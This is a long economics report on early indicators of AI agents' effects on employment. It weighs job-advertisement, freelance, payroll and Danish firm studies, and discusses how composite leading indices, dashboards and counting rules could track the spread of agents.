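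### Why both studies can be right

The two studies measured different things at different times.

| | Liu and Webber | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements up to | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Sample | 1.05 million firms, and 72 industries | 1,784 listed companies |
| Exposure | Reported AI use, or demand for AI skills | Response of share price to agentic tokens |
| Agentic share of OpenRouter tokens in the last month | 11.8% | 67.3% |

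The studies largely agree about AI in general. Liu and Webber found no decline in job advertisements where more firms used AI, and the broad AI beta predicted no decline over three or six months. The studies disagree mainly about agents, which BTOS does not measure separately. Liu and Webber had at most two months of advertisements from after the release of Claude Code 2.0, when even the agentic beta had only begun to predict a decline.

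Comparing industries could also miss recruiting that shifts between rivals in the same industry. Borri and colleagues compared companies within industries, so they could detect such a shift.

Neither study directly tests whether companies that use agents advertise fewer jobs, because the agentic beta doesn't measure actual use and the surveys don't measure agents specifically. Repeating Liu and Webber's industry regression with data from after November 2025 would be an easy next step. The reworded BTOS series now covers a full year, which is long enough for a six-month lag. If reported AI use still predicted no decline in job advertisements during a year in which agents spread rapidly, the betas would be more likely to reflect something other than agents. Evidence of a decline would mean that two quite different measures gave the same result.

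### Do freelance contracts respond sooner?

Many researchers expect AI to affect freelancers before employees. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* gives two reasons. A client can let a contract lapse without paying severance, and freelance work usually consists of a defined task, such as writing a blog post, that a language model may be able to do. WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) reports that Reshef and Hui chose to study freelancers on the marketplace Upwork for similar reasons. Hui expected "a more immediate effect" there because the market has little friction.

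Upwork has been promoting its records as an early sign of which skills employers will want, including for full-time jobs, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). In November 2026, Upwork and OpenAI published a joint study, *Work at the Frontier*. It found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew, with clients asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI creates work, although they also have data that outsiders lack.

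Independent studies have found declines among the most exposed freelancers. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that they had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings. This implies that their earnings per contract fell by about 3%, which a count of contracts would not show. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Siddiq and Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, which found that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rates became better ones.

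Recent falls in new projects look much larger. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. But all projects on the platform fell by 19.1%, so the entry-level share fell by only about 13%. AI could have contributed to the platform-wide decline, but so could clients moving to other marketplaces.

Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less. Some of that decline may come from clients combining tasks, as the study with OpenAI describes. If a client who once hired three people to write, illustrate and build a web page now hires one person to do it all with AI, three contracts become one, but total spending might not fall. Forecasters therefore need to follow total spending and hours as well as the number of contracts. They could also track the size of the contracts being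 lost, because if agents are becoming able to do longer tasks, the losses should spread from contracts worth a few hundred dollars to larger ones.

Freelance work is quite likely to fall before employment does. Suppose firms suddenly need 30% less of some kind of work. If all their freelancers have one-month contracts, the firms can make the cut within a month. If they rely on employees leaving at Klarna's rate of about 20% a year, the same cut takes about 19 months.

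A firm can stop advertising jobs as quickly as it can stop hiring freelancers, so freelance demand won't necessarily fall before job advertisements do. Advertisements might fall first, because a manager who expects agents to take over work can stop hiring but keep paying freelancers until the agents are ready. In that case, freelance demand would indicate what AI can already replace, while job advertisements would indicate what managers expect it to replace.

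The dates so far do not show whether freelance work or junior employment fell first. Reshef and Hui looked for changes on Upwork shortly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The relative fall in junior employment that Hosseini and Lichtinger found began in the first quarter of 2023, so any lead in freelance work was probably short. A better test would follow the same occupation in both markets. For example, an analyst could check whether spending on freelance translation fell before advertisements for staff translators did, and then repeat the check for bookkeepers and web designers.

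## Payroll records and the hiring of young workers

Payroll records show whether firms that advertise jobs go on to hire. Large payroll companies process the pay of millions of workers every month, so their records can reveal a change in employment within weeks. Researchers can also split the records by age, which helps because a fall in hiring affects young people first.

### Why hiring moves before employment

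A firm that expects to need fewer people usually leaves posts empty before it dismisses anyone. That way it pays no severance, and it can start recruiting again if its plans for AI fail. Suppose a share $\delta$ of the staff leaves each year, and hiring falls permanently by a share $c$ from the level that kept staff numbers steady. After $t$ years, employment will have fallen by

$$c\,[1-(1-\delta)^t]$$

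If hiring falls by a quarter and 20% of staff leave each year, as at Klarna, employment is down 5% after one year and 9% after two. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls much faster, because about a quarter of them turn 26 each year and others quit. If half leave the group each year, it shrinks by 12.5% after one year and 19% after two.

A fall in hiring hurts young workers whatever causes it. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) notes that young adults rely on new vacancies, so they are often the first to suffer when firms stop expanding. *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment in Canada to weak hiring rather than to workers losing or leaving jobs. Falling youth employment is therefore an early sign of trouble in the labor market, but linking it to AI requires comparing young people whose jobs AI affects more with those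 whose jobs it affects less.

### The Canaries study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made this comparison in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, using a published score of how much of each occupation's work language models could do.

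Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Dismissals do not explain the gap, because the share of young workers who left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

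The study's headline figure has risen from 13% to 16% to 19% in successive versions, which overstates how fast the gap is widening. The first two figures came from regressions that controlled for changes affecting a whole firm, while the 19% is the simple comparison above. By that measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025.

The researchers also help run a monthly dashboard. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes the dashboard's first sample, a fixed set of 25,000 firms over the five years to April 2026. Since November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. At those rates, employment in the most exposed fifth would have fallen by about 18% relative to the least exposed fifth by April 2026.

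The fixed set of firms leaves out those that opened, closed or changed payroll provider. The five-year window also moves forward each month, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* explains, so the set of firms changes between releases and figures for past months can change too. The comparison group, the least exposed fifth of occupations, is also small. It held 6.4% of the sample's jobs in November 2022, while the most exposed fifth held 38.3%.

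National data show a much smaller gap than ADP's records. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, young workers' employment from 2022 to 2024 grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth (95% confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more). The comparable gap at ADP's firms was 13.2 points. The two sources' results are very similar for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where changes to the survey's weights explain some of the difference. Young people who don't get jobs at ADP's customers may also find similar jobs at other firms, which ADP's records would not show.

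### Interest rates and the pandemic

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that these increases explain the pattern better than AI does. They note that almost half of the fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs had come by June 2023, only seven months after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) also reports their claim that the downturn began months before the release. Google sells AI and may prefer this explanation, but few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within seven months.

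Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the argument by controlling for how strongly each occupation's employment had responded to interest rates in the past. The estimated gap hardly changed, partly because the most sensitive occupations, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. But the sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

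A stricter test compares young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note, reports that the decline became significant only in 2024 under this test, and acknowledges that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) later reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that, after they improved their data, the within-firm estimates still pointed the same way but depended more on the exact method.

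The gap kept widening until at least June 2026, even though interest rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell. This is stronger evidence against interest rates as the main cause.

Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. By November 2022, this fall had reversed the earlier rise. If the end of the boom were the whole explanation, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points. Something other than AI that started in late 2022 could also have caused this further fall.

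### Remote work and education

Remote work may discourage firms from hiring juniors, who learn by working near experienced colleagues, and it is most common in the kinds of office job that AI affects most. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they included both AI exposure and remote work in the same regression, remote work was still linked to weaker junior hiring, but the link with AI exposure shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

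Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could and still found a link with AI. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and judged seniority from people's roles, whereas the ADP study used payrolls and age. The table below gives the ADP study's estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that had used ADP since 2018. It shows how much less their employment grew between November 2022 and June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

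| Allowing for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Jobs that combine high exposure to AI with little remote work are the most useful for separating the effects of AI and remote work. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, mostly work on site, but AI could partly take over their work. Among jobs that people cannot do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations, which remote work alone cannot explain. But few of these jobs are in the most exposed fifth, so the test is limited. The University of Warwick's *New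 research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* calls for detailed data on which workplaces have adopted AI, which would allow a direct comparison of remote workplaces with and without it.

Allowing for education makes the largest difference in the table, roughly halving the gap, but this result is hard to interpret. AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, so occupations may be exposed partly because they employ many graduates. Allowing for education would then remove some of AI's real effect. Alternatively, graduates may be struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. That cannot be the whole explanation, because even in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

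A general hiring slowdown could also widen the gap. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a slowdown affects them just as they enter the 22-to-25 group. The gap also appears among jobs that do not require a degree, where this is less of a problem. But AI exposure does not explain all of young people's employment problems. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* found that growth in the employment rate of young adults lagged behind that of other workers at every level of education.

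The study's best evidence that AI plays a role comes from how people use it. Using Anthropic's records, the researchers separated occupations where users mostly delegate tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in delegation, and the link weakened with age. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. However, sorting chats into occupations is error-prone, as the comparison of chat logs with Bick and colleagues' worker survey showed.

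### Danish firms that adopted AI

Exposure scores describe what AI could do, but not which employers use it. Denmark's statistical office asks firms about their AI use every year, and a government register records every wage payment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023.

The researchers projected each firm's employment from its 2021 and 2022 trend, then measured how far actual employment differed from that projection. They compared the results for firms that adopted AI with those for firms in the same industry that reported no AI use. Relative to the non-users, adopters' employment was 6% below the projection after two years and 11% below by late 2025. Reduced hiring accounted for the gap, and wages did not change.

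Only adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff fell behind, and the shortfall reached about 15% by late 2025. Larger adopters stayed on their earlier path but moved employment from exposed to less exposed occupations. That shift may explain why the Canaries study finds a gap despite having few small firms in its sample, since it compares occupations rather than the headcounts of whole firms.

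The main weakness is the extended trend. If the method overestimated adopters' normal growth by three percentage points a year relative to other firms, it would show a 6% gap after two years even if AI had no effect. This is a real risk, since a firm that grew quickly after the pandemic could easily have slowed anyway. Adopters and other firms matched their trends closely before 2023, but this is weak evidence that the trends would have continued, because the researchers fitted them to that same period. But employment at adopters fell 25% below trend in exposed occupations and only 7% in others, a difference that a simple error in the trend would not obviously produce.

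The estimated fall also depends on the method. A June version, *Prompting Change*, put it at about 8% over two years, or about 14% when the researchers weighted non-adopters to resemble adopters more closely. They do not claim that AI caused the fall, because a firm that wants to employ fewer people may adopt AI for that reason.

Employment also fell in Danish industries that are more exposed to AI, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of this decline to adoption. The rest arose because those industries had more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. Attributing the whole difference between industries to adoption would therefore overstate its effect. The Canaries study compares occupations rather than industries, but it could have a similar problem.

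Another Danish study reached a different conclusion. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* describes how Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked official monthly records to surveys of which workers used chatbots and which employers encouraged their use. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, they found the same differences by age as the Canaries study, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. This may be because employees use chatbots without encouragement, so the comparison firms had AI too. Because both studies use Danish registers, researchers could classify the same firms by reported AI use and by encouragement, then check which better predicts a fall in hiring.

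A wider European study, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, also found that AI did not reduce firms' employment in the short run, while raising productivity by 4%. The study covered more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. The researchers predicted AI adoption at European firms from adoption at similar US firms, so that a European firm's own plans to shrink would not distort the comparison. The Danish decline may therefore be specific to small firms, to Denmark or to the method.

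### How long the effect takes to appear

If the Danish estimates are right, the gap widened by about three percentage points a year at first. How soon anyone could detect it depends on how precise the data are. The confidence band from the same firms' annual accounts ran from about −8% to +5%, too wide to reveal a 6% fall. More precise monthly payrolls might reveal a 3% fall after one year. A reasonable estimate of the delay from adoption to a visible effect on a firm's employment is therefore one to two years, although the survey dates adoption only to a calendar year. The study was not published until September 2026, about three years after the firms adopted AI.

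These firms adopted AI during the first wave of chatbots, mainly to generate text and code, so the delay may differ for agents. At the Danish pace, firms that started using agents in January 2026 would be about 3% below their earlier path in January 2027 and 6% below a year later. Agents could have an effect sooner because they can complete whole tasks. Borri and colleagues found fewer job advertisements at exposed companies within six months of Claude Code 2.0's release.

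The US data so far show no acceleration in the shortfall for young workers. In the Canaries study, it grew by roughly 5.6 percentage points a year up to July 2025 and by roughly 4.4 points a year from then to June 2026. Yet the agentic share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 8.5% to 63.8% between June 2025 and June 2026. Either agents had not yet had time to affect payrolls, or something else drives most of the shortfall.

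### Revisions to official employment figures

Payroll companies have records only for their own customers, so the national job total comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its monthly survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026). Some reply late, so the Bureau revises each month's estimate in the next two monthly reports.

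Once a year, the Bureau makes a larger correction, the benchmark revision, by comparing its estimate for March with a nearly complete count based mainly on employers' unemployment-insurance tax records. Washington Examiner's *Payroll job count to be revised down by 911,000, BLS says* reports that this quarterly count covers more than 95% of US jobs. The Bureau publishes a preliminary revision in late summer and the final one the following February, so the final figure for March 2026 will not appear until February 2027. Calculated Risk's *Employment* (2025) reproduces the first preliminary figure in the table, and the others come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) and *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026).

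| Month | Preliminary revision | Final revision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | −911,000 (−0.6%) | −862,000 (−0.5%) |
| March 2026 | −79,000 (−0.1%) | Due February 2027 |

The final revision for 2025 was more than twice the ten-year average size of 0.2%. If the error built up evenly over the year, the original figures overstated job growth by about 72,000 a month. The revision for 2026 was small partly because errors cancelled out. The estimate for private employment fell by 178,000, so the estimate for government employment must have risen by about 99,000. Percentage revisions are usually larger for individual industries than for the total, which makes AI's effects harder to detect in a single industry.

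Berger (2026) noted in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that the tax-record count due on 2 December 2026 could change the revision expected from the preliminary benchmark.

These revisions are about as large as the effects researchers are looking for. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of young workers in the Canaries study were in the two most exposed groups. A gap of 21 percentage points for young workers in those groups equals about 0.9% of all jobs, or 0.25% a year, which is close to an average benchmark revision and half the size of the 2025 one. If the national gap is nearer the household survey's 2.2 points, the effect is only about 0.05% of jobs a year. Both figures would be smaller if the young people found other work.

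The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and aggregate employment in the government's monthly household survey. That result is evidence against large job losses across the economy, but a fall confined to young workers could easily go unnoticed in the aggregate figures. Denmark's central bank also found no clear effect on total employment. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, took this to mean that people who might have joined AI-adopting firms had found jobs elsewhere.

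Hiring by age is a better early-warning indicator than total employment, and US administrative records already cover it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a study of these records by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau. In the study, early-career hiring fell in industries exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release, although some of the decline may have begun earlier. The study compares industries within states rather than occupations, so it cannot separate a bank's young programmers from its young tellers.

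## Composite leading indices

None of the series examined so far gives a warning about agents that is both early and reliable. Economists who forecast recessions have had the same problem for decades. They usually deal with it by using fixed rules to combine several leading indicators into a single series, called a composite leading index.

The best-known composite leading index is the Leading Economic Index for the United States. The Conference Board, a business membership organisation and think tank, took it over from the Department of Commerce in 1995. Its ten components include orders for goods, building permits, share prices and new claims for unemployment benefit.

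### How the Leading Economic Index works

The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001) sets six requirements for a component, though no single series fully meets all of them. A component should move with the business cycle, turn at a consistent interval before it, and have an economic reason for doing so. Its data should be collected reliably and published promptly, and shouldn't fluctuate erratically from month to month.

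Recessions also have different causes, so an indicator that gives good warning of one kind can miss another. Marcellino (2005), in *Leading Indicators*, attributes the two US recessions of the early 1980s mostly to tight monetary policy, and the 2001 recession to the collapse of share prices and too much investment.

The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes* gives the arithmetic. For most components, the Board measures the monthly change with a symmetric formula:

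$$x_t = 200\,\frac{X_t - X_{t-1}}{X_t + X_{t-1}}$$

A series that rises from 100 to 110 and then returns to 100 changes by +9.5% and −9.5%. The ordinary formula gives +10% and −9.1%, which do not cancel out.

The Board then weights each component by the inverse of its volatility. If $v_i$ is the standard deviation of component $i$'s monthly changes, its weight is

$$r_i = \frac{1/v_i}{\sum_j 1/v_j}$$

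Without these weights, share prices, which often move by several per cent in a month, would drown out the length of the factory working week, which hardly moves at all. The Board adds up the weighted changes, then adds a constant so that the index grows on average as fast as the Board's coincident index, which measures current economic activity. The total, $g_t$, is the month's growth in the leading index, and the Board cumulates it to get the level:

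$$I_t = I_{t-1}\,\frac{200 + g_t}{200 - g_t}$$

Some components come out too late for the monthly release, so the Board forecasts them from their past values. It recalculates the weights and the whole history of the index about once a year.

### Other targets and other weights

The OECD's index for the United States, as Marcellino described it in 2005, was meant to predict when industrial production would turn relative to its long-run trend, so a slowdown could count as a downturn even if output kept growing. The Conference Board's index is meant to predict when economic activity itself will start to fall or recover. To build its index, the OECD removed the trend from each component, smoothed what was left, put the components on a common scale and gave them equal weights.

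Stock and Watson (1989), in *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*, used a statistical model to build a leading index. They started with about 280 series and kept the seven that together best predicted growth in economic activity over the next six months. They gave more weight to series that had helped to predict this growth. They also published an estimate of the chance that the economy would be in a recession six months later.

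The Conference Board's weights do not reflect how well each component predicts, which Marcellino lists as one of several criticisms. But they are easy to explain and leave little room for overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in past data. Studies that average several forecasts have also found that equal weights work well in practice.

### Token use rises and advertisements fall

Suppose an analyst builds an index for agents from two components, token use and job advertisements. The figures are invented, and the changes use the symmetric formula.

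| | Token use | Job advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of monthly changes | 20% | 2% |
| Weight | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Change this month | +30% | −3% |
| Contribution to the index | +2.7 | −2.7 |

With the unrounded weights of 1/11 and 10/11, the index changes by exactly zero, even though each component moved by one and a half standard deviations, in opposite directions.

If both components were imperfect measures of the same thing, the zero would be reasonable, because one unusually high reading and one unusually low one would suggest that the true value is somewhere in the middle. Business-cycle indices roughly meet this condition, since factory orders and building permits both tend to fall before a recession.

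Token use and job advertisements may measure different things. If agents are taking over work, token use should rise as advertisements fall, the pattern Borri and colleagues found at companies whose share prices moved with agentic tokens. An index meant to warn of a fall in junior hiring should then count a drop in advertisements as positive. With the sign reversed, the index rises by 5.5 instead of staying at zero. Business-cycle indices already treat unemployment claims this way, since claims rise when the economy weakens. For agents, the correct sign depends on what the index is meant to predict. It may also differ between advertisements for people who build agents and advertisements for people whose work agents can do.

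The zero also depends on counting a 30% monthly rise in token use as positive, even though that is slower than usual. Agentic tokens on OpenRouter grew by an average of about 50% a month between June 2025 and June 2026, or 41% by the symmetric formula. The Conference Board's trend adjustment would not solve this, because it shifts the growth of the whole index by a constant and cannot show which component fell short of its usual growth.

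Revising the weights can also change the result. Token use may become steadier as the number of customers grows and each accounts for less of the total. If its standard deviation fell from 20% to 10%, its weight would rise to 0.17 and the same two changes would raise the index by 2.5. An annual recalculation could therefore change a month's reading from neutral to positive long afterwards.

### The index with the data of the time

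The economists Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested the Leading Economic Index in 1991, using the versions available to forecasters in the 1970s and 1980s. Adding the index had clearly improved forecasts of industrial production with revised data, but most of the benefit disappeared with the original data. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, say that all of it disappeared and that forecasts from industrial production's own past were often the best. Marcellino calls the results unclear because they varied with the forecast horizon and the number of lags.

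Data revisions were one reason. Another was that the index's compilers had changed its components and methods over the years. Croushore (2008) argues in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* that the index predicted past recessions well only because its compilers had built it to explain them, and that they changed the method after the index failed in real time.

In *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003) defended the index for their employer, the Conference Board. They argued that most changes to the components were made because better data became available or old data were discontinued, not to improve the fit. They also objected to judging the index by how well it forecasts industrial production, because industrial production covers a small and shrinking part of the economy. When they forecast the coincident index instead, the leading index improved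 the forecasts, even in the versions published at the time. But they acknowledged that the 1996 change of components had removed two false signals from the record, and that they could not rule out overfitting.

Heij and colleagues repeated the test with data from 1989 to 2009 and got nearly the opposite of both earlier results. The leading index reduced the mean squared error of real-time forecasts of industrial production by 7% to 15%, which makes a typical error about 4% to 8% smaller. It did not improve forecasts of the coincident index. Heij and colleagues suggest that McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Victor Zarnowitz found a benefit in a related paper because most of their models used figures that forecasters would not have had at the time.

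Revisions to the target probably explain part of the difference. The first and final estimates of monthly growth had a correlation of 0.85 for industrial production but only 0.55 for the coincident index, so forecasters who relied on the index's latest figures often started with inaccurate data. Any index of agents would have the same problem if its target were a survey that statisticians later revised or reworded.

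### The recession of 1990

Stock and Watson gave their index a fairer test than most, because they fixed the model using data up to September 1988 and then published its forecasts every month from May 1989. For over a year, its errors in forecasting growth were half as large as in the data used to build it. But the index gave no warning of the sharp contraction that began in October 1990.

In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, Stock and Watson (1993) concluded that the cause was the choice of indicators, not the model's mathematics or its definition of a recession. They explained in the paper's 1992 version that the index relied on financial variables, but monetary policy had not been especially tight before this recession. They had chosen the components using data in which interest rates were excellent predictors.

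Stock and Watson then checked 45 indicators, and almost all had failed. The few that signalled a sharp contraction included building permits, share prices, consumer expectations and help-wanted advertising. The case for rebuilding the index around these is weak, because the indicators that worked in 1990 had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. Stock and Watson also pointed out that nobody had a way to identify them beforehand.

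The next recession supported their caution. In *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform during the 2001 Recession?*, Stock and Watson (2003) found that the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates was among the few indicators that gave some warning of it. An analyst who had stopped using interest rates as an indicator after 1990 would have lost one of the better signals for 2001.

### The recession that did not come

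The Conference Board also has a rule that signals a recession when its index has fallen fast enough over six months and more than half of the components have fallen too. In the Handbook, the threshold was an annual rate of −3.5%. Applied to past data, the rule picked up all six recessions since 1959, with one clear false alarm in 1966 and two borderline ones. Its average lead was five and a half months, but it gave a month's warning or less in 1981 and 1990.

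Those results partly reflect hindsight, because the Board already knew the dates of the recessions when it set the threshold. It has also changed the threshold since. The threshold was −4.2% in *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* (2023) and −4.4% in *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Declined in September* (2024).

The rule signalled a recession between 2022 and 2024, but none followed. The index was still falling in September 2025, by 2.1% over six months, according to The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Declined Again in September* (2025).

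The index's components probably explain much of the false alarm. After a 2012 redesign, five of the ten concerned manufacturing or housing, and others reflected interest rates and credit. The Federal Reserve's rate increases affected all of these directly. Most Americans work in services, which the index hardly covers, and service employers kept hiring.

The Handbook defends the index by comparing its false alarms to a tropical storm that turns into a rain shower. It argues that the conditions for a recession were there, and that growth did weaken after some of the earlier false signals. This defence has some merit, but if a slowdown also counts as a success, the index can hardly be wrong. Forecasters would need to say in advance how much of a slowdown they expected. Marcellino mentions another defence, that policymakers may act on a warning and prevent the recession. That is hard to believe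 of 2022 and early 2023, when the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates.

Correct signals can also arrive too late to be useful. Under an old rule of thumb, three monthly falls in a row in the index mean a recession is coming. The Handbook lists 13 such runs between 1959 and 2000 and treats nine as genuine signals. But it dates each run from its first month, while an observer had to wait for the third month's figure, which at the time came out about five weeks after the month ended. With both delays, only three of the nine signals would have been available before the recession began.

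### What carries over to agents

The Leading Economic Index's formula could be used with any set of monthly series, but the evidence behind the index would not apply to AI agents. Two of the six requirements for a component are that it follows the cycle and that it turns at a consistent interval before the cycle does. These can only be checked against past cycles, and agents have started to spread only once. Stock and Watson had almost 30 years of data, including five recessions, and their index still missed the sixth.

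The OECD's approach is even harder to transfer, because it removes the trend from each series to isolate the cycle, and forecasters of a spreading technology want to know the trend. A trend line flexible enough to follow an S-shaped curve would absorb most of the spread of agents and leave little in the cycle. With a stiffer trend line, ordinary adoption would appear in the cycle as a large boom.

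An analyst could try to learn the weights from sectors that adopted agents early instead of from past cycles, as with lead times. This would still leave the problem Stock and Watson had in 1990, since the indicators that worked in early sectors may not work in late ones. For example, token use could be a good guide to the spread of agents in software, where one job can take dozens of requests, but a poor one in an industry where firms use agents for short tasks.

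A composite index is easier to justify for AI capabilities than for the spread and effects of agents. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines the results of many tests, and a better model tends to do better on most of them, so there is little doubt that a higher score on any test should raise the index. An index of agents' spread and effects would have to combine measures that can move in opposite directions for good reasons.

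### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched the Takeoff Tracker in June and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. It reports its indicators separately, without combining them into one index, and follows the economist William Nordhaus's research on whether computing could lead to explosive growth.

It covers 12 indicators for the United States and classifies each by how strongly it supports the idea that AI is causing explosive growth. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three mild evidence and two strong evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concluded that the evidence overall was not decisive.

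Its three published examples show why the labels need care. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, showed no break from recent years. Information-processing equipment made up a rising share of firms' equipment, which the Lab counts as mild evidence, but the share had only returned to its early-2000s level. The Lab counts the share of national income going to owners of capital as strong evidence because it keeps rising, but it was already rising long before agents existed, so AI need not be the cause.

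An average would hide how the evidence is spread across the indicators. Scoring no evidence as 0, mild evidence as 1 and strong evidence as 2 gives the tracker a total of 7 out of a possible 24. Seven indicators with mild evidence and five with none would give the same total but reflect a very different economy, without strong evidence on any indicator.

A dashboard lets readers pick the indicator they like, and with 12 to choose from, one may well show a pattern by chance. The Lab reduces this risk by publishing the rules it uses to classify each indicator, but a journalist can still write only about the capital share.

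The tracker also gives little early warning of agents' spread, because productivity and the capital share come last in the supposed chain from capability to economic effects.

### Three signals out of five

A counting rule is a compromise between an index and a dashboard. For example, an analyst might choose five indicators, set a threshold for each, and issue a warning when at least three cross their thresholds. Economists have long used similar counts, called diffusion indexes, which show how many components of an index are rising. The Conference Board uses one in its recession rule so that a steep fall in one component alone cannot trigger a warning.

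The benefit can be large. Suppose each signal has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, as in the earlier example, and rapid adoption follows in 25% of periods.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 80% | 20% | 57% |
| Three of five, independent signals | 94% | 6% | 84% |
| Three of five, signals identical half the time | 87% | 13% | 69% |

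The middle row assumes that the five signals' errors are independent. The last row assumes that in half of all periods, chosen at random, something makes all five signals give the same reading. This overlap removes more than half of the improvement in precision, and if the signals always matched, combining five would be no better than using one.

Many indicators of the spread of agents would move together too often. When Anthropic releases a better coding model, tokens on OpenRouter, signed commits on GitHub and downloads of connectors can all jump in the same month, mostly because of programmers. A rule based on those three and two others would trigger a warning whenever programmers got a new tool. It would be better to take one indicator from each kind of source, such as usage records, payments, surveys, job advertisements and payrolls.

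That choice delays the warning. If the five signals came 12, 9, 5, 2 and 0 months before the target moved, the rule would give only five months' warning, because it requires three signals. Publication lags would shorten that further. A counting rule also gives a signal that barely crosses its threshold the same weight as one that doubles.

In *Predicting U.S. Business Cycle Turning Points Using Real-Time Diffusion Indexes*, Stekler and Zhao found that diffusion indexes built from a large set of real-time data, along with good judgement, would have predicted the 2008 recession or at least identified it as it happened. The judgement is difficult to test, since it is easier to judge well about 2008 after the fact.

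For agents, the safest choice at present is a dashboard with published thresholds, plus a counting rule fixed in advance for anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer. Small indices could still be useful for indicators that should move in the same direction. A use index could combine tokens, payments and survey answers, and a hiring index could combine job advertisements and the hiring of young workers. In the example with token use and job advertisements, a reader would see the use index rise and the hiring index fall.

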